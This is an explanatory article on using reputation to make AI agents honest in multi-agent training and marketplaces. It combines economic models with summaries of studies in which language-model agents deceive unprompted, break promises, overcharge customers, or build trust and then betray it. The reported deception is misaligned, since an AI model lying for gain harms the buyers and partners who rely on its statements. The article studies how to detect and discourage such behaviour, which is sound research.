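# Reputation as an incentive for honesty in multi-agent training and AI agent marketplaces

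## Why lying pays in a single encounter and what reputation changes

Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that others use when deciding how to treat it. Merchants, lenders and online sellers have long relied on it when dealing with people they barely know. A seller who cheats today loses some of tomorrow's customers, and may stay honest for that reason alone. Researchers are now trying to give AI agents the same incentive to be honest. An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf. It might haggle over a price or, as in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), write product listings and compete with other merchants for customers.

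An agent may deal with a counterpart only once. An encounter is one complete interaction, such as a sale or a negotiation. Deception means causing a counterpart to believe something the agent has reason to think false, for gain. In an isolated encounter, the agent keeps the gain and someone else bears the harm. *The Point of No Return* (2026) placed language models in five environments where deception was strategically useful, including a car sale in which the seller could conceal facts and a negotiation that depended on claims about outside offers. The models deceived even though no prompt asked them to. The dataset holds 2,500 honest and 2,500 deceptive runs from each model, so it is evidence that models deceive unprompted but does not show how often.

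### Reward that stops when the episode ends

Reinforcement learning can teach the same behaviour without anyone intending it. The learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Developers usually divide this experience into episodes. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which the algorithm adds up the learner's reward before the environment returns to its starting state. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard setting, in which nothing that happens in one episode changes how the next one works.

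Suppose a developer trains an agent to sell used cars and treats each sale as one episode. The car on offer has a failing gearbox. The agent earns a reward of 3 for the sale if it mentions the fault and 10 if it hides it. A buyer who was deceived discovers the fault a week later. By then the algorithm has credited the 10 and ended the episode, and the agent is dealing with a new buyer who doesn't know about the earlier sale, so the complaint has no effect on the agent's reward. Over thousands of sales, training makes the agent more likely to hide faults because hiding them earns a higher reward.

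Making an agent more patient does not make it value rewards that come after a reset. Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly multiply a reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, and a developer can set this factor close to 1 so that the agent plans far ahead. *Deep SPI* (2025) gives the usual definition of a state's value in episodic tasks, under which reaching the reset state multiplies all later rewards by zero. If the reset comes at the end of a negotiation, a seller can be very patient within the negotiation and still give no weight to what follows it.

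A model's incentives depend on how far ahead its reward reaches, regardless of what the simulator resets. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time that training actively punishes a model for not optimizing. Training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about what happens after that. By this definition, a car seller whose reward included next month's sales would have an incentivized episode of at least a month, even if the simulator brought in a new buyer every few minutes.

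A developer could instead penalize the lie before the episode ends. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) does this with a reward, given at the end of the conversation, that combines the task outcome with a deception penalty. To compute the penalty, the method uses a language model as judge and tracks what the listener has come to believe. This can work as long as the judge can recognize the lie by the end of the conversation. In a simulator, the developer knows about the gearbox and can tell the judge. In a live sale, quite possibly only the seller knows, and the transcript looks fine. Reputation is a way to penalize lies that are discovered later.

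### Talk that costs nothing and goods that hide their faults

Economists study why a buyer would believe a seller as a question of cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may affect what the listener believes. Such talk can be perfectly informative. In the paper's first example, an applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer, Rayco, has a demanding job and an undemanding one. Sally does well only in the job that fits her ability, so she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her.

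They then change one payoff, so that the demanding job gives Sally 2 whatever her ability. The undemanding job still gives her 1 if her ability is low and 0 if it is high. A low-ability Sally will therefore claim high ability too, and the claim carries no information. Rayco initially thinks high and low ability are equally likely. It expects 0.5 from offering the demanding job and 1.5 from offering the undemanding one, so it offers everybody the undemanding one. Because a low-ability Sally would lie, an honest high-ability Sally gets 0 instead of the 2 she would get if Rayco could believe her.

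Farrell and Rabin describe a case between these extremes, taken from the economists Crawford and Sobel. If Sally wants to exaggerate only a little, vague statements can be credible even when precise ones can't, because the next-higher vague claim would get her a job above the one she wants. How much talk can convey depends on how closely the two sides' interests agree, and in the gearbox sale they hardly agree at all.

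Promises run into the same trouble. Farrell and Rabin illustrate it with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game that recurs throughout research on cooperation. If both partners in a venture work hard, each gets 7. If both slack, each gets 6. A slacker with a hard-working partner gets 8 and leaves the partner with 5. Slacking pays better whatever the other does, so "I will work hard" is something each would like the other to believe and neither has reason to carry out. A broken promise here is at once a false statement and a refusal to cooperate, but an experiment that records only effort has measured cooperation. It cannot tell an agent that lied about its plans from one that announced it would slack. (People, Farrell and Rabin add, seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. Language models may too, so the incentive alone does not settle what a given model will do.)

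Buyers who cannot trust descriptions protect themselves by paying less, and that can ruin the market. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market where only sellers know the quality of each car. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth its quality to the seller and one and a half times that to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. At a price of 1, however, only owners of cars with quality up to 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. Lowering the price drives out the best remaining cars, and the average car left is again worth less to a buyer than the price. This happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

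Akerlof counts both lost trade and the money that cheated buyers lose as costs of dishonesty. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, add that language stops being useful because an honest description sounds the same as a dishonest one. In their model, having some honest sellers makes trade more likely only if a further condition, which they call traceability, rules out arbitrage.

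Akerlof also argues that when buyers judge goods by a market average, most of the return on good quality goes to sellers as a group, and very little goes to the seller who supplied it. He points to brand names as a remedy, because they give each seller its own record and let disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future.

### When honesty pays

A simple model can show how much future business it takes to keep a seller honest. Suppose a seller earns h from an honest encounter and a larger amount, d, from a deceptive one. Counterparts detect a lie with probability p. Once they do, nobody deals with the seller again, so it earns nothing more. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight of the next encounter's payoff relative to this one's. It can represent either patience or the chance that there will be a next encounter, and the algebra is the same.

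An agent that is always honest earns h + δh + δ²h and so on, which sums to h/(1 − δ). Everything after the first term comes to δh/(1 − δ). This is the continuation value, what the agent expects to earn from all later encounters if it keeps its present standing. A lie gains d − h now and, with probability p, forfeits the continuation value. Honesty is at least as good when

d − h ≤ p · δh/(1 − δ),

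and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (d − h)/(d − h + p·h).

A habitual liar faces the same threshold as an agent considering a single lie. Comparing the habitual liar's expected earnings, d/(1 − δ(1 − p)), with the h/(1 − δ) from honesty gives the same inequality.

For the car seller, h = 3 and d = 10, so a lie gains 7.

| Lies detected | Lowest discount factor at which honesty pays | Continuation value this implies | Expected later sales, if δ is the chance of another sale |
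|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Half | about 0.82 | 14 | 4.7 |
| One in ten | about 0.96 | 70 | 23.3 |

With perfect detection, the prospect of two or three more sales is enough to make honesty pay. If buyers detect only one lie in ten, the seller needs the prospect of more than twenty, because it must have ten times as much to lose. If the objective contains no later encounter, as for an agent whose episode ends with the sale, δ and the continuation value are both zero, and lying pays even when every lie is detected.

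The formula makes reputation look more effective than it is. It assumes that exposure is immediate and that exclusion is total and permanent. It also assumes that no encounter is known to be the last, since a seller in a known last encounter has nothing left to lose. Finally, it assumes that the gain from lying is the same in every sale. A seller with δ = 0.9 in a market that detects half of all lies has a continuation value of 27, so a lie costs it 13.5 on average, and it will disclose the gearbox. But the same seller will lie in one unusual sale where deception pays 20. A long record of honesty in small sales is therefore weak evidence that a seller will be honest in a large one.

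### What reputation needs

The loss in the formula deters lying only if the agent has a lasting identity, its record reflects the truth, its counterparts act on that record, and its objective includes the later loss. Any of these conditions can be missing in training or in a marketplace.

A bad record hurts an agent only if the agent has to keep it. If a seller can freely drop its name and return under a new one with the same standing as before, detection has no consequences for it, and p might as well be zero. On a marketplace, this depends on how hard it is to open another account. Ordinary episodic training erases records by default, because sellers have no history after each reset.

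Besides missing lies, the record can brand honest sellers as liars. If this happens with probability q in each encounter and leads to the same exclusion, an honest seller has less future income to protect, and the threshold becomes (d − h)/(d − h + p·h − q·d). For the car seller, with half of lies detected, a false-accusation rate of 10% raises the required discount factor from 0.82 to 0.93. At 15%, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. In general, p must be more than d/h times as large as q, which for the car seller means more than 3.3 times, so the more tempting the lie, the more accurate the record must be. Buyers who never open the gearbox lower p, and buyers who blame the seller for damage they did themselves raise q. A simulated market can avoid both errors by logging the true state of every car, but real markets have no such log.

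Even an accurate record doesn't deter lying if buyers ignore it. Suppose seven buyers in ten refuse to deal with a known liar, while the other three never check the record and deal on the usual terms. The liar then earns 10 in three encounters out of ten, an average of 3 per encounter, which is what an honest seller makes. Lying earns this seller less than honesty only if more than 70% of buyers refuse. In a training environment, the buyers may be scripts or models that never see the seller's history, in which case none of them will refuse.

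The remaining condition is that later losses must matter to the seller. A human shopkeeper already wants to keep the shop, but an AI agent must have a goal that depends on future sales. For an agent still in training, this means changing the training loop so that lost sales affect its reward. A deployed model whose weights no longer change needs another way to learn about lost sales, such as sales figures in its prompt, and must also have a goal that gives it a reason to act on them. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* distinguishes a merchant that is honest because of its instructions from one that lies when lying has no consequences and stops when lying loses it sales. Only the second merchant is responding to reputation. If an experiment's agents are instructed to be honest and also given ratings, researchers must separate the two effects before attributing honesty to the ratings.

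## Partners who remember

A buyer who discovers a faulty gearbox a week after buying a car can still punish the seller by buying the next car elsewhere. This is direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how it treated you before. It requires only that the buyer remembers the seller and has future business to withhold. The seller's reputation is private in this case, because other buyers can't act on what this buyer knows unless the buyer tells them. A public record would also warn buyers who have never dealt with the seller.

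A private reputation puts less of the seller's income at risk. Suppose the car seller has a discount factor of 0.9, which gives it a continuation value of 27, and ten regular customers who are each equally likely to come in next. If everybody hears about a lie, the seller gains 7 but loses the whole 27. If only the cheated customer knows, the seller loses a tenth of that, or 2.7, so it does better to cheat each customer once. With these numbers, a private reputation keeps the seller honest with a customer only if that customer brings in at least 26% of its trade.

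### A known last round

Even a partner that provides all of an agent's trade can't deter it from cheating when both know which encounter will be the last. In Farrell and Rabin's joint venture, each partner gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. If the same pair plays ten rounds, both will slack in round ten, because each does better by slacking whatever the other does and there is no later round in which to retaliate. In round nine, each knows the other will slack in round ten regardless, so working hard earns no goodwill and both slack then too. The same argument applies to each earlier round, so they slack from the start.

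Economists call this reasoning backward induction. It implies that a promise to work hard is as empty in the first of ten rounds, or even a thousand, as in a single encounter.

People often cooperate anyway. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explains this by assuming that one player thinks there is a small chance the other follows tit for tat, which means working hard at first and then copying the partner's last move.

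A small chance of meeting a tit-for-tat partner can be enough to make working hard worthwhile. For a rough calculation, suppose a player thinks that one partner in ten follows tit for tat and the other nine always slack. If the player works hard until its partner slacks, it loses 1 against a slacker, in the first round only, compared with slacking throughout. Against tit for tat, it earns 7 in every round, whereas slacking throughout would earn 8 in the first round and 6 in each later one, so it gains N − 2 over N rounds. The expected gain is greater than the expected loss if 0.1(N − 2) > 0.9, so working hard is worth trying with more than eleven rounds to go.

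A calculating partner can work this out too, so it has a reason to pose as a tit-for-tat player. The first time it slacks, it reveals that it was posing, and the other stops working hard in later rounds. Both may therefore work hard for most of the game, until too few rounds remain for posing to be worthwhile.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use a similar small doubt about payoffs to explain how a chain store can gain a reputation for toughness in a game of fixed length. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model on people and found that it predicted their play well. These results concern cooperation, but the argument also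 applies to any promise that a player would rather break.

### Trust built up and then spent

A partner that behaves well only to appear trustworthy will stop when keeping up that appearance no longer benefits it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this problem. One agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives it doesn't know, and the other can show that it is reliable only through its actions. An adviser, whether friendly or hostile, becomes credible by giving accurate and valuable information, so a hostile adviser has a reason to tell the truth for a while. At some point, it may gain more by using the trust it has built to tell one large lie.

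If honest advice earns an adviser 1 per round and its discount factor is 0.9, staying honest forever is worth a total of 10. A single lie that earns more than 10 therefore pays better, even if the listener is certain to catch it and never trusts the adviser again. If the listener would catch only half of such lies, a lie pays better once it earns more than 5.5.

The listener can protect itself by never letting that much depend on one decision. The adviser's record may not help much. Suppose the listener initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. Three accurate reports in a row would raise the chance that the adviser is friendly from 50% to 89% if hostile advisers lied half the time from the outset, but would leave it at 50% if hostile advisers always told the truth while the stakes were small.

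Language models have built trust and then betrayed it in Avalon, a board game of hidden roles. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are evil, and only the evil players and one good player, Merlin, know who is who. Leaders propose teams for missions, and everyone votes on each team. Evil players on a team can secretly make the mission fail, or let it succeed so that the others keep choosing them. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) reports 188 games between GPT-5.1 agents. At medium or high reasoning effort, evil players let early missions pass and sabotaged later ones in 9 of 12 games. At low effort, they did so in none of 6 matched games and in 27 of 76 others. The prompts told evil players to deceive, so the games did not test whether the models would do this unprompted.

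Ellawela's main result on reputation is that agents praised in early games took part in more missions in later ones. The same five agents played 50 games in a row. After each game they learned everybody's role and wrote notes on one another, which were included in later prompts. Ellawela counted the favourable words, such as "trustworthy" and "reliable", in the notes from the first 20 games. Over the remaining 30, the two agents with the most praise took part in 46% more missions than the two with the least. Not counting the times a leader chose itself, the gap was 38%.

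This measures whom the agents trusted. It doesn't show that anybody lied less, or that the trust was deserved. The game deals roles at random, so a good name earned in one game says nothing about which side a player is on in the next. The notes called one agent, Alice, "straightforward" 28 times after it had played a good role and once after an evil one. An agent that happened to draw good roles early on could have collected more praise without behaving any differently. (By game 35, some agents were warning each other against relying on past games for this reason.)

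Memory may have made deception slightly harder. Evil players won 40 of 60 games when agents kept their notes and 48 of 60 when they did not, though chance could produce a gap of that size.

### Broken promises over ten rounds

Lying is part of the rules in Avalon, but *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used games in which agents chose what to promise and whether to keep the promise. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do. Afterwards it saw what everyone had announced and done, and gave each partner a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short comment. Its next planning prompt included these scores and comments. Agents were told to maximize their outcome but not how many rounds there would be, so they could not reason backward from a known last round.

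The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. In groups made up of a single model, agents broke about 49% of their announcements on average across the 18 combinations of model and game. In about 79% of those cases, the agent's private plan named a different action from the one it then announced. That share ranged from 4.5% for GPT-5.2 in a game where one player must volunteer or everyone suffers to 100% for Llama in a game about visiting a bar that is fun only when it is less than half full. For GPT-5.2 in the bar game, the figure is more than 96% in the paper's introduction but about a third when calculated from its detailed results. The model also generates the written plan, and Shi and colleagues caution that the plan may not reflect what drove the choice.

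The rate of broken announcements changed over the ten rounds in four ways.

| Pattern | Model and game | Broken in round 1 | Broken in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | GPT-5.2, splitting a restaurant bill | 90% | 92% |
| Stays high | Llama, going to the bar | 100% | 99% |
| Falls quickly | Claude, splitting a restaurant bill | 100% | 21% |
| Falls quickly | GPT-5.2, paying into a shared pool | 97% | 5% |
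| Falls gradually | Claude, fishing in a shared lake | 95% | 41% |
| Rises | GPT-5.2, volunteering | 10% | 33% |

The rate of broken announcements can fall, as it would if reputation were working, without agents treating each other any better. In the restaurant game, five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. The Claude agents averaged 2 throughout because they kept ordering the expensive dish, though they mostly stopped promising not to. GPT-5.2 did much the same in the shared pool game, contributing almost nothing by the last round. Claude did cooperate more in that game, and its average contribution rose from nothing to about two tokens out of five as its broken announcements fell from 100% to 8%.

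The opposite happened with Llama in the restaurant. Its agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one in nearly every round, breaking 98% of their announcements. Everyone was better off than if the agents had ordered what they announced, so although the announcements were false, they are hard to call deception for gain.

Every group in the study had memory, so it is unclear how much of any fall was due to the trust scores. Agents also saw their own payoffs, which could have taught them that a false promise gained them nothing. Memory did not help an agent that kept believing promises. In the restaurant game, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would. It earned 0.02 per round, compared with 2.62 for the Claude agents. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, even though the Llama agent saw what the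 others had actually ordered after each round.

### Switching memory on and off

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) compares credence goods markets with and without memory. Credence goods are services, such as medical treatment, where customers cannot easily judge what they needed, even afterwards. Four experts and four consumers, all GPT-5.1 agents, traded either once or for 16 rounds. Each consumer had a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the experts knew which. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem.

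This left experts three ways to cheat. They could give the cheap treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), give the expensive one for a small problem (over-treatment), or give the cheap one and charge for the expensive one (overcharging). Overcharging is the closest to a lie, since the bill misstates what the expert did.

Erlei and Meub also varied the market's rules. In a free market, experts could do all three. Under verifiability, they had to charge for the treatment they gave, which ruled out overcharging. Under liability, they had to solve the problem, which ruled out under-treatment. The researchers also either gave experts no stated objective or told them to maximize their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, or to maximize the total payoff of both.

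With a single round and a free market, experts with no objective or a selfish one always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price, and consumers stayed away from them. The fair-minded and total-maximizing experts were mostly honest, but only the total-maximizers, which charged very little, attracted consumers. Liability brought in every consumer by guaranteeing a solution, although experts with no objective or a selfish one still overcharged. Erlei and Meub ran liability for only one round, so their liability results provide no evidence about memory.

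In the 16-round markets, experts either kept the same name throughout or received shuffled names every round. Consumers saw only their own past dealings, so an expert could build a private reputation with a consumer only under a fixed name. Because the agents knew how many rounds there would be, standard theory predicts, by backward induction, that fixed names make no difference.

The table shows the paper's regression estimates of how fixed names affected what experts planned to do. Income is the total for all eight agents per round, first with shuffled names and then with fixed ones. A dash means the rules exclude the behaviour or the paper gives no estimate.

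| Rules | Experts' objective | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Overcharging | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free market | None stated | Lower | – | Lower | 14.6 → 20.2 |
| Free market | Own payoff | No clear change | – | Lower | 15.2 → 9.8 |
| Free market | Fairness | No clear change | Higher | No clear change | 22.2 → 21.4 |
| Free market | Total payoff | Lower | Higher | Lower | 21.7 → 21.4 |
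| Verifiability | None stated | Lower | Slightly higher | – | 8.0 → 15.2 |
| Verifiability | Own payoff | Lower | No clear change | – | 9.9 → 12.6 |
| Verifiability | Fairness | Higher | Lower | – | 19.6 → 21.0 |
| Verifiability | Total payoff | Lower | Higher | – | 23.5 → 21.2 |

Reputation reduced some kinds of fraud, but the assigned objective mattered far more. In the free market, experts with no stated objective under-treated 87% of their customers with big problems when they had fixed names, and nearly 100% when they didn't. The fair-minded and total-maximizing experts rarely under-treated anyone, with or without fixed names. The default and selfish experts planned to cheat almost every time from the start, whereas Sobel's theory would suggest honest early rounds and a later betrayal.

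In the free market, default experts planned slightly less overcharging under fixed names, but the overcharging that consumers experienced rose from 61.5% to 100%. The two measures can differ because the plans cover every expert, while consumers bought from only some of them. Remembering an expert's name evidently did not lead consumers to the honest ones.

Erlei and Meub found that consumers chose mainly by price. Consumers of selfish experts earned a total of 55 over the 16 rounds with memory and 160 without it, when names were shuffled. They would have earned 102 if they had all stayed out of the market. With memory, they still went back to experts who had cost them money, as long as the price was low.

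Part of the trouble is that consumers remembered payoffs, which don't always reveal overcharging. A consumer with a small problem who gets the cheap treatment at the high price ends up with the same amount as one with a big problem who gets the proper treatment. Under-treatment is easier to notice because the problem remains. People face the same difficulty, yet reputation seems to have worked better on them. In an earlier human experiment with almost the same set-up, which Erlei and Meub use for comparison, overcharging fell from 79% to 62% when sellers were identifiable.

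A second experiment gave agents direct information about honesty. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) placed 20 GPT-5-mini agents in a game where they build industry and armies and can raid their neighbours. Everybody loses if their combined activity uses up a shared biosphere. Agents announced whom, if anyone, they would attack next turn. The researchers varied whether the prompt said that lying was allowed, and whether it included a summary of how well each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions. The simulator compiled the summary, so it was more reliable than a partner's own memory and closer to a public record.

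Agents' announcements turned out false 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% of the time with it. The summary of past truthfulness left the overall rate about the same. It reduced how often agents promised peace and then attacked, but these betrayals never exceeded about 2% of announcements. Most false announcements were threats after which the agent either did not attack or attacked a different neighbour. The researchers did not record the agents' private plans, so the figures also include cases where an agent honestly changed its mind.

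Memory and permission to lie both improved survival, so survival was not a reliable sign of honesty. The survival rate was 26% with neither, 32% with memory alone, 40% with permission to lie alone, and 47% with both. Memory and permission to lie also each increased the amount of biosphere left at the end. Groups with permission to lie did better even though they told more lies and fought more. This may be partly because permission mostly added bluffs and misdirection and hardly any broken promises of peace, but the experiment does not establish the cause. Memory did not lower the overall rate of lying, so that cannot explain its benefit.

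### Memory in a prompt and learning in training

Memory alone did not reliably reduce deception in these tests. Of the two experiments that measured dishonesty with and without memory, one found small, uneven reductions in fraud and the other found no change in the rate of false announcements. One reason may be that direct reciprocity deters lying only if victims retaliate, and some agents in the restaurant and repair markets remembered being cheated but went back anyway.

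All four experiments supplied memory as text in a prompt, and none of them trained the models. An agent in such a test must work out from its notes and instructions that lying now will lose it trade later. Training could change behaviour more directly. If partners refused to trade with known liars during training, and the lost trade lowered the agent's reward, each update would make lying less likely, even if the agent never reasoned about its reputation. The weak results from prompted memory are therefore little evidence of whether such training would work.

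For the same reason, the falling rates of broken promises are not evidence of lasting honesty. The Claude agents were keeping 92% of their announcements by the tenth round of the shared-pool game, but they broke all of them in the first round of each fresh run, when they no longer had their notes.

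## Carrying reputation across training episodes

Training can penalize a lie for losing a customer only if the algorithm links the lie to the loss. It can't do that when each sale is a separate episode. Linking them requires four changes to the training loop.

### Four changes to the loop

An ordinary training loop scores one sale, adjusts the seller's weights, and erases everything else before the next sale. To make reputation matter, a developer has to change this loop in four ways.

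1. Give the seller an identifier, such as "seller 17", that survives the reset. The seller's record must sit outside the simulated sale, where the reset can't clear it. Seller 17's sales must also run in order, which is a nuisance for training systems that run many episodes in parallel.
2. Show each new buyer the record attached to that identifier.
3. Use buyers who respond to the record, either because a script tells them to refuse known liars or because they have learned to.
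4. Include seller 17's later earnings in its return, which is the total reward that the algorithm tries to increase.

Sellers benefit from lying again if any one of these is missing. Without a lasting identifier, the complaint about the gearbox attaches to a seller that no longer exists. If buyers can't see the record, or ignore it, lying in this sale doesn't affect the next one.

The fourth change is the easiest to overlook because the simulation looks right without it. Suppose seller 17 hides the gearbox fault and earns 10, and the next buyer reads the complaint and leaves without buying. An algorithm that scores each episode separately credits the 10 to the lie, and the 0 to whatever the seller said to the second buyer, who had already decided to leave. Training therefore keeps making the lie more likely, even though the logs show the seller losing customers for lying.

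### Three ways to make later sales count

The most direct way to include later earnings is to put many sales in one episode. For example, after each sale the simulator could bring in another buyer with probability 0.9 and otherwise end the episode, which gives ten sales on average. The seller's return is the sum of its earnings, so a lie that loses later sales lowers the return without any change to the learning algorithm.

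Episodes should end at a random point because a fixed end brings back the problem of the known last round. Suppose buyers detect half of all lies and shun known liars, and the car seller can tell that its episode has exactly 50 sales. The seller does best to be honest for 48 sales and lie in the last two, when too few sales remain to make a clean record worth keeping. Once buyers learned to expect this, the seller would start lying earlier, by backward induction.

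Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put many encounters in one episode but fix its length. Ten agents meet in random pairs over 50 steps and form opinions of one another, and all opinions return to zero when the next episode begins. Reputation therefore outlasts an encounter but never crosses a reset. (The agents are small reinforcement learners in donation games and a coin-collecting game, so the experiments measure cooperation and not honesty.)

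Long episodes can be slow to learn from. It may take dozens of sales to show how much one lie reduced the seller's reward, and luck in those sales obscures the effect. A developer can instead keep each sale as its own episode and carry a value estimate across the reset. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate future reward, and they normally set this estimate to zero when the episode ends. Here, the algorithm would add the estimated value of the record the seller has after the sale.

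With a discount factor of 0.9, a clean record is worth 27 to an honest car seller, and a known liar's record is worth nothing. If buyers detect half of all lies, an honest sale scores 3 + 27 = 30. A lie scores an average of 10 + 13.5 = 23.5, because the seller has an even chance of losing the clean record.

This works only if the estimate takes the record as an input. Otherwise, it gives the same figure for an honest seller and a known liar, and lying appears better by the full 7. Song and colleagues' value estimate takes reputation as an input, including the agent's guess at its own reputation. The agents in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also base their choices on their own and their neighbours' reputations. Even with this input, the estimate may be useless at first. If it starts at zero for every record, lying looks better until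 the algorithm has seen enough sellers turned away.

The third possibility is to calculate the expected later loss in advance and subtract it from the seller's reward as soon as the seller lies. Here the expected loss is 13.5, so the developer subtracts 13.5 for each lie, and no later sale has to take place. However, somebody must recognize the lie and estimate how often buyers would discover it and how much trade the seller would then lose. If buyers later become more or less careful, the penalty will be wrong until the developer updates it.

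All three designs put honesty 6.5 ahead of a single lie when the estimates are right.

| Design | Score for honesty | Score for one lie | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long episode with a random end | 30 | 23.5 | Slow, noisy learning |
| Value estimate carried across the reset | 30 | 23.5 | Depends on an estimate that starts out wrong |
| Immediate penalty | 3 | −3.5 | Someone must recognize the lie and price it |

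Some researchers tie reward to reputation more loosely. LR2, a method that Song and colleagues use for comparison, multiplies an agent's reward by a factor based on its neighbours' opinion of it. With their settings, an agent with the best possible reputation keeps all of its reward, a neutral reputation halves it, and the worst reduces it to zero. This makes a good reputation valuable even if it brings in no trade. Song and colleagues warn that such rewards need careful balancing to avoid unintended behaviour.

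### Discounting by the turn

A developer can make all four changes and still lose the incentive through the choice of discount factor. The factor usually applies at every step, and a conversation has many steps. Over a 20-turn sale, even a high factor of 0.99 per turn comes to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82 per encounter.

The car seller's discount factor is 0.818. If buyers detect every lie, honesty is more profitable than lying when the discount factor is above 0.70, so 0.818 is high enough. If buyers detect only half of the lies, the threshold rises to 0.824, and the seller's discount factor is slightly too low.

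| Lies detected | Longest sale at which honesty pays, at 0.99 per turn | Factor per turn needed for a 20-turn sale |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35 turns | 0.982 |
| Half | 19 turns | 0.9903 |
| One in ten | 4 turns | 0.998 |

A random end makes this worse, because the discount factor is then multiplied by the chance of another sale. With a 90% chance of another sale and a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, the factor per encounter falls to 0.74, and honesty is the better strategy only if buyers detect about 84% of lies. With language models, the discount also depends on what counts as a step. If the algorithm discounts by 0.99 for every token (a word or part of a word), a sale that takes 500 tokens leaves the next one with less than 1% of its weight.

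The simplest remedy is to apply a single discount factor between encounters and not to discount within them. The developer can then choose that factor to suit the expected rate of detection.

### Partners who learn as well

Scripted buyers respond to a seller's record as the developer specified, so a seller trained against them may learn only the script's rules. For example, if the script refuses sellers with a proven false statement, the seller can learn to mislead without stating anything false. Population training replaces the scripted buyers with a pool of agents that are also learning. For each sale, the program draws a seller and a buyer from the pool, lets them trade, updates the seller's record and trains both. Buyers lose money on bad cars, so they have an incentive to learn which records predict bad sales.

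The pool can get stuck in a state where records are useless. If nearly every seller lies at the start, a clean record may show only that nobody has caught the seller yet. Buyers then gain little from reading records and learn to ignore them, so sellers gain nothing from keeping theirs clean. A developer might avoid this by starting with some buyers who always check records and some sellers who are always honest, then gradually removing them.

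Training also makes records go out of date, because they describe an earlier version of the seller. Seller 17 may have earned its ten good reviews before the last thousand updates to its weights, and those updates may have taught it to lie. Counting only recent sales would help, but each record would be less certain because it would be based on fewer sales.

Song and colleagues describe a related difficulty, which is that an agent's choices depend on its opinions of others, while the usefulness of those opinions depends on how everybody is choosing, and both are changing at once. Their method trains each agent's choices on opinions that already reflect the latest encounter. It also nudges each agent's opinions towards the average among its neighbours, so that gossip becomes more consistent. They report that shared standards of reputation and cooperation emerged together when all the agents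 were learning. Buyers and sellers might not arrive at honesty in the same way, since false statements can be much harder to observe than a refusal to help.

### Penalizing deception directly

A developer can also skip reputation and penalize lying directly. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* tested this with a seller trying to persuade a buyer to visit a house. The house has five possible features, such as a garage and a quiet neighbourhood. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature before and after the conversation. The deception score, called belief misalignment, is how far the buyer's beliefs moved away from the truth, divided by the number of times the seller spoke.

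Because the score is based on beliefs, it can detect misleading omissions as well as false statements. Across 60 conversations from four tasks, it correlated at 0.79 with human ratings of deception, higher than any of the four other measures in the study.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on about 9,700 pairs of conversations. The most successful run used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with minimizing deception as its only objective. It reduced belief misalignment to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model. Asking a model to be truthful was much less dependable, as a larger Llama model with that instruction scored 0.75, worse than any of the trained models.

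The model trained with PPO was more honest but did worse at the task, with an average task reward of 0.40, compared with 0.53 for the instruction-tuned model. The paper does not treat this drop as significant, and scores varied widely between conversations, but a drop of about a quarter would be expected when a seller stops hiding a house's faults. Supervised fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations kept the task reward at 0.52 and reduced misalignment to 0.25.

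The result might be weaker under a different test, for two reasons. Belief misalignment was both the training reward and the measure of success, so the seller could have learned to exploit errors in the judging model as well as to deceive less. The buyer also believed nearly everything the seller said. The study trained and tested the seller only on houses.

Unlike reputation, a direct penalty can punish lies that no buyer would ever discover. But it needs a judge that can spot the lie in time, and honesty is still unprofitable without the penalty, whereas reputation rewards an honest seller with later sales. If real customers also keep records, an agent whose goal depends on sales can still have that incentive after training ends.

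### Waiting for the customer to find out

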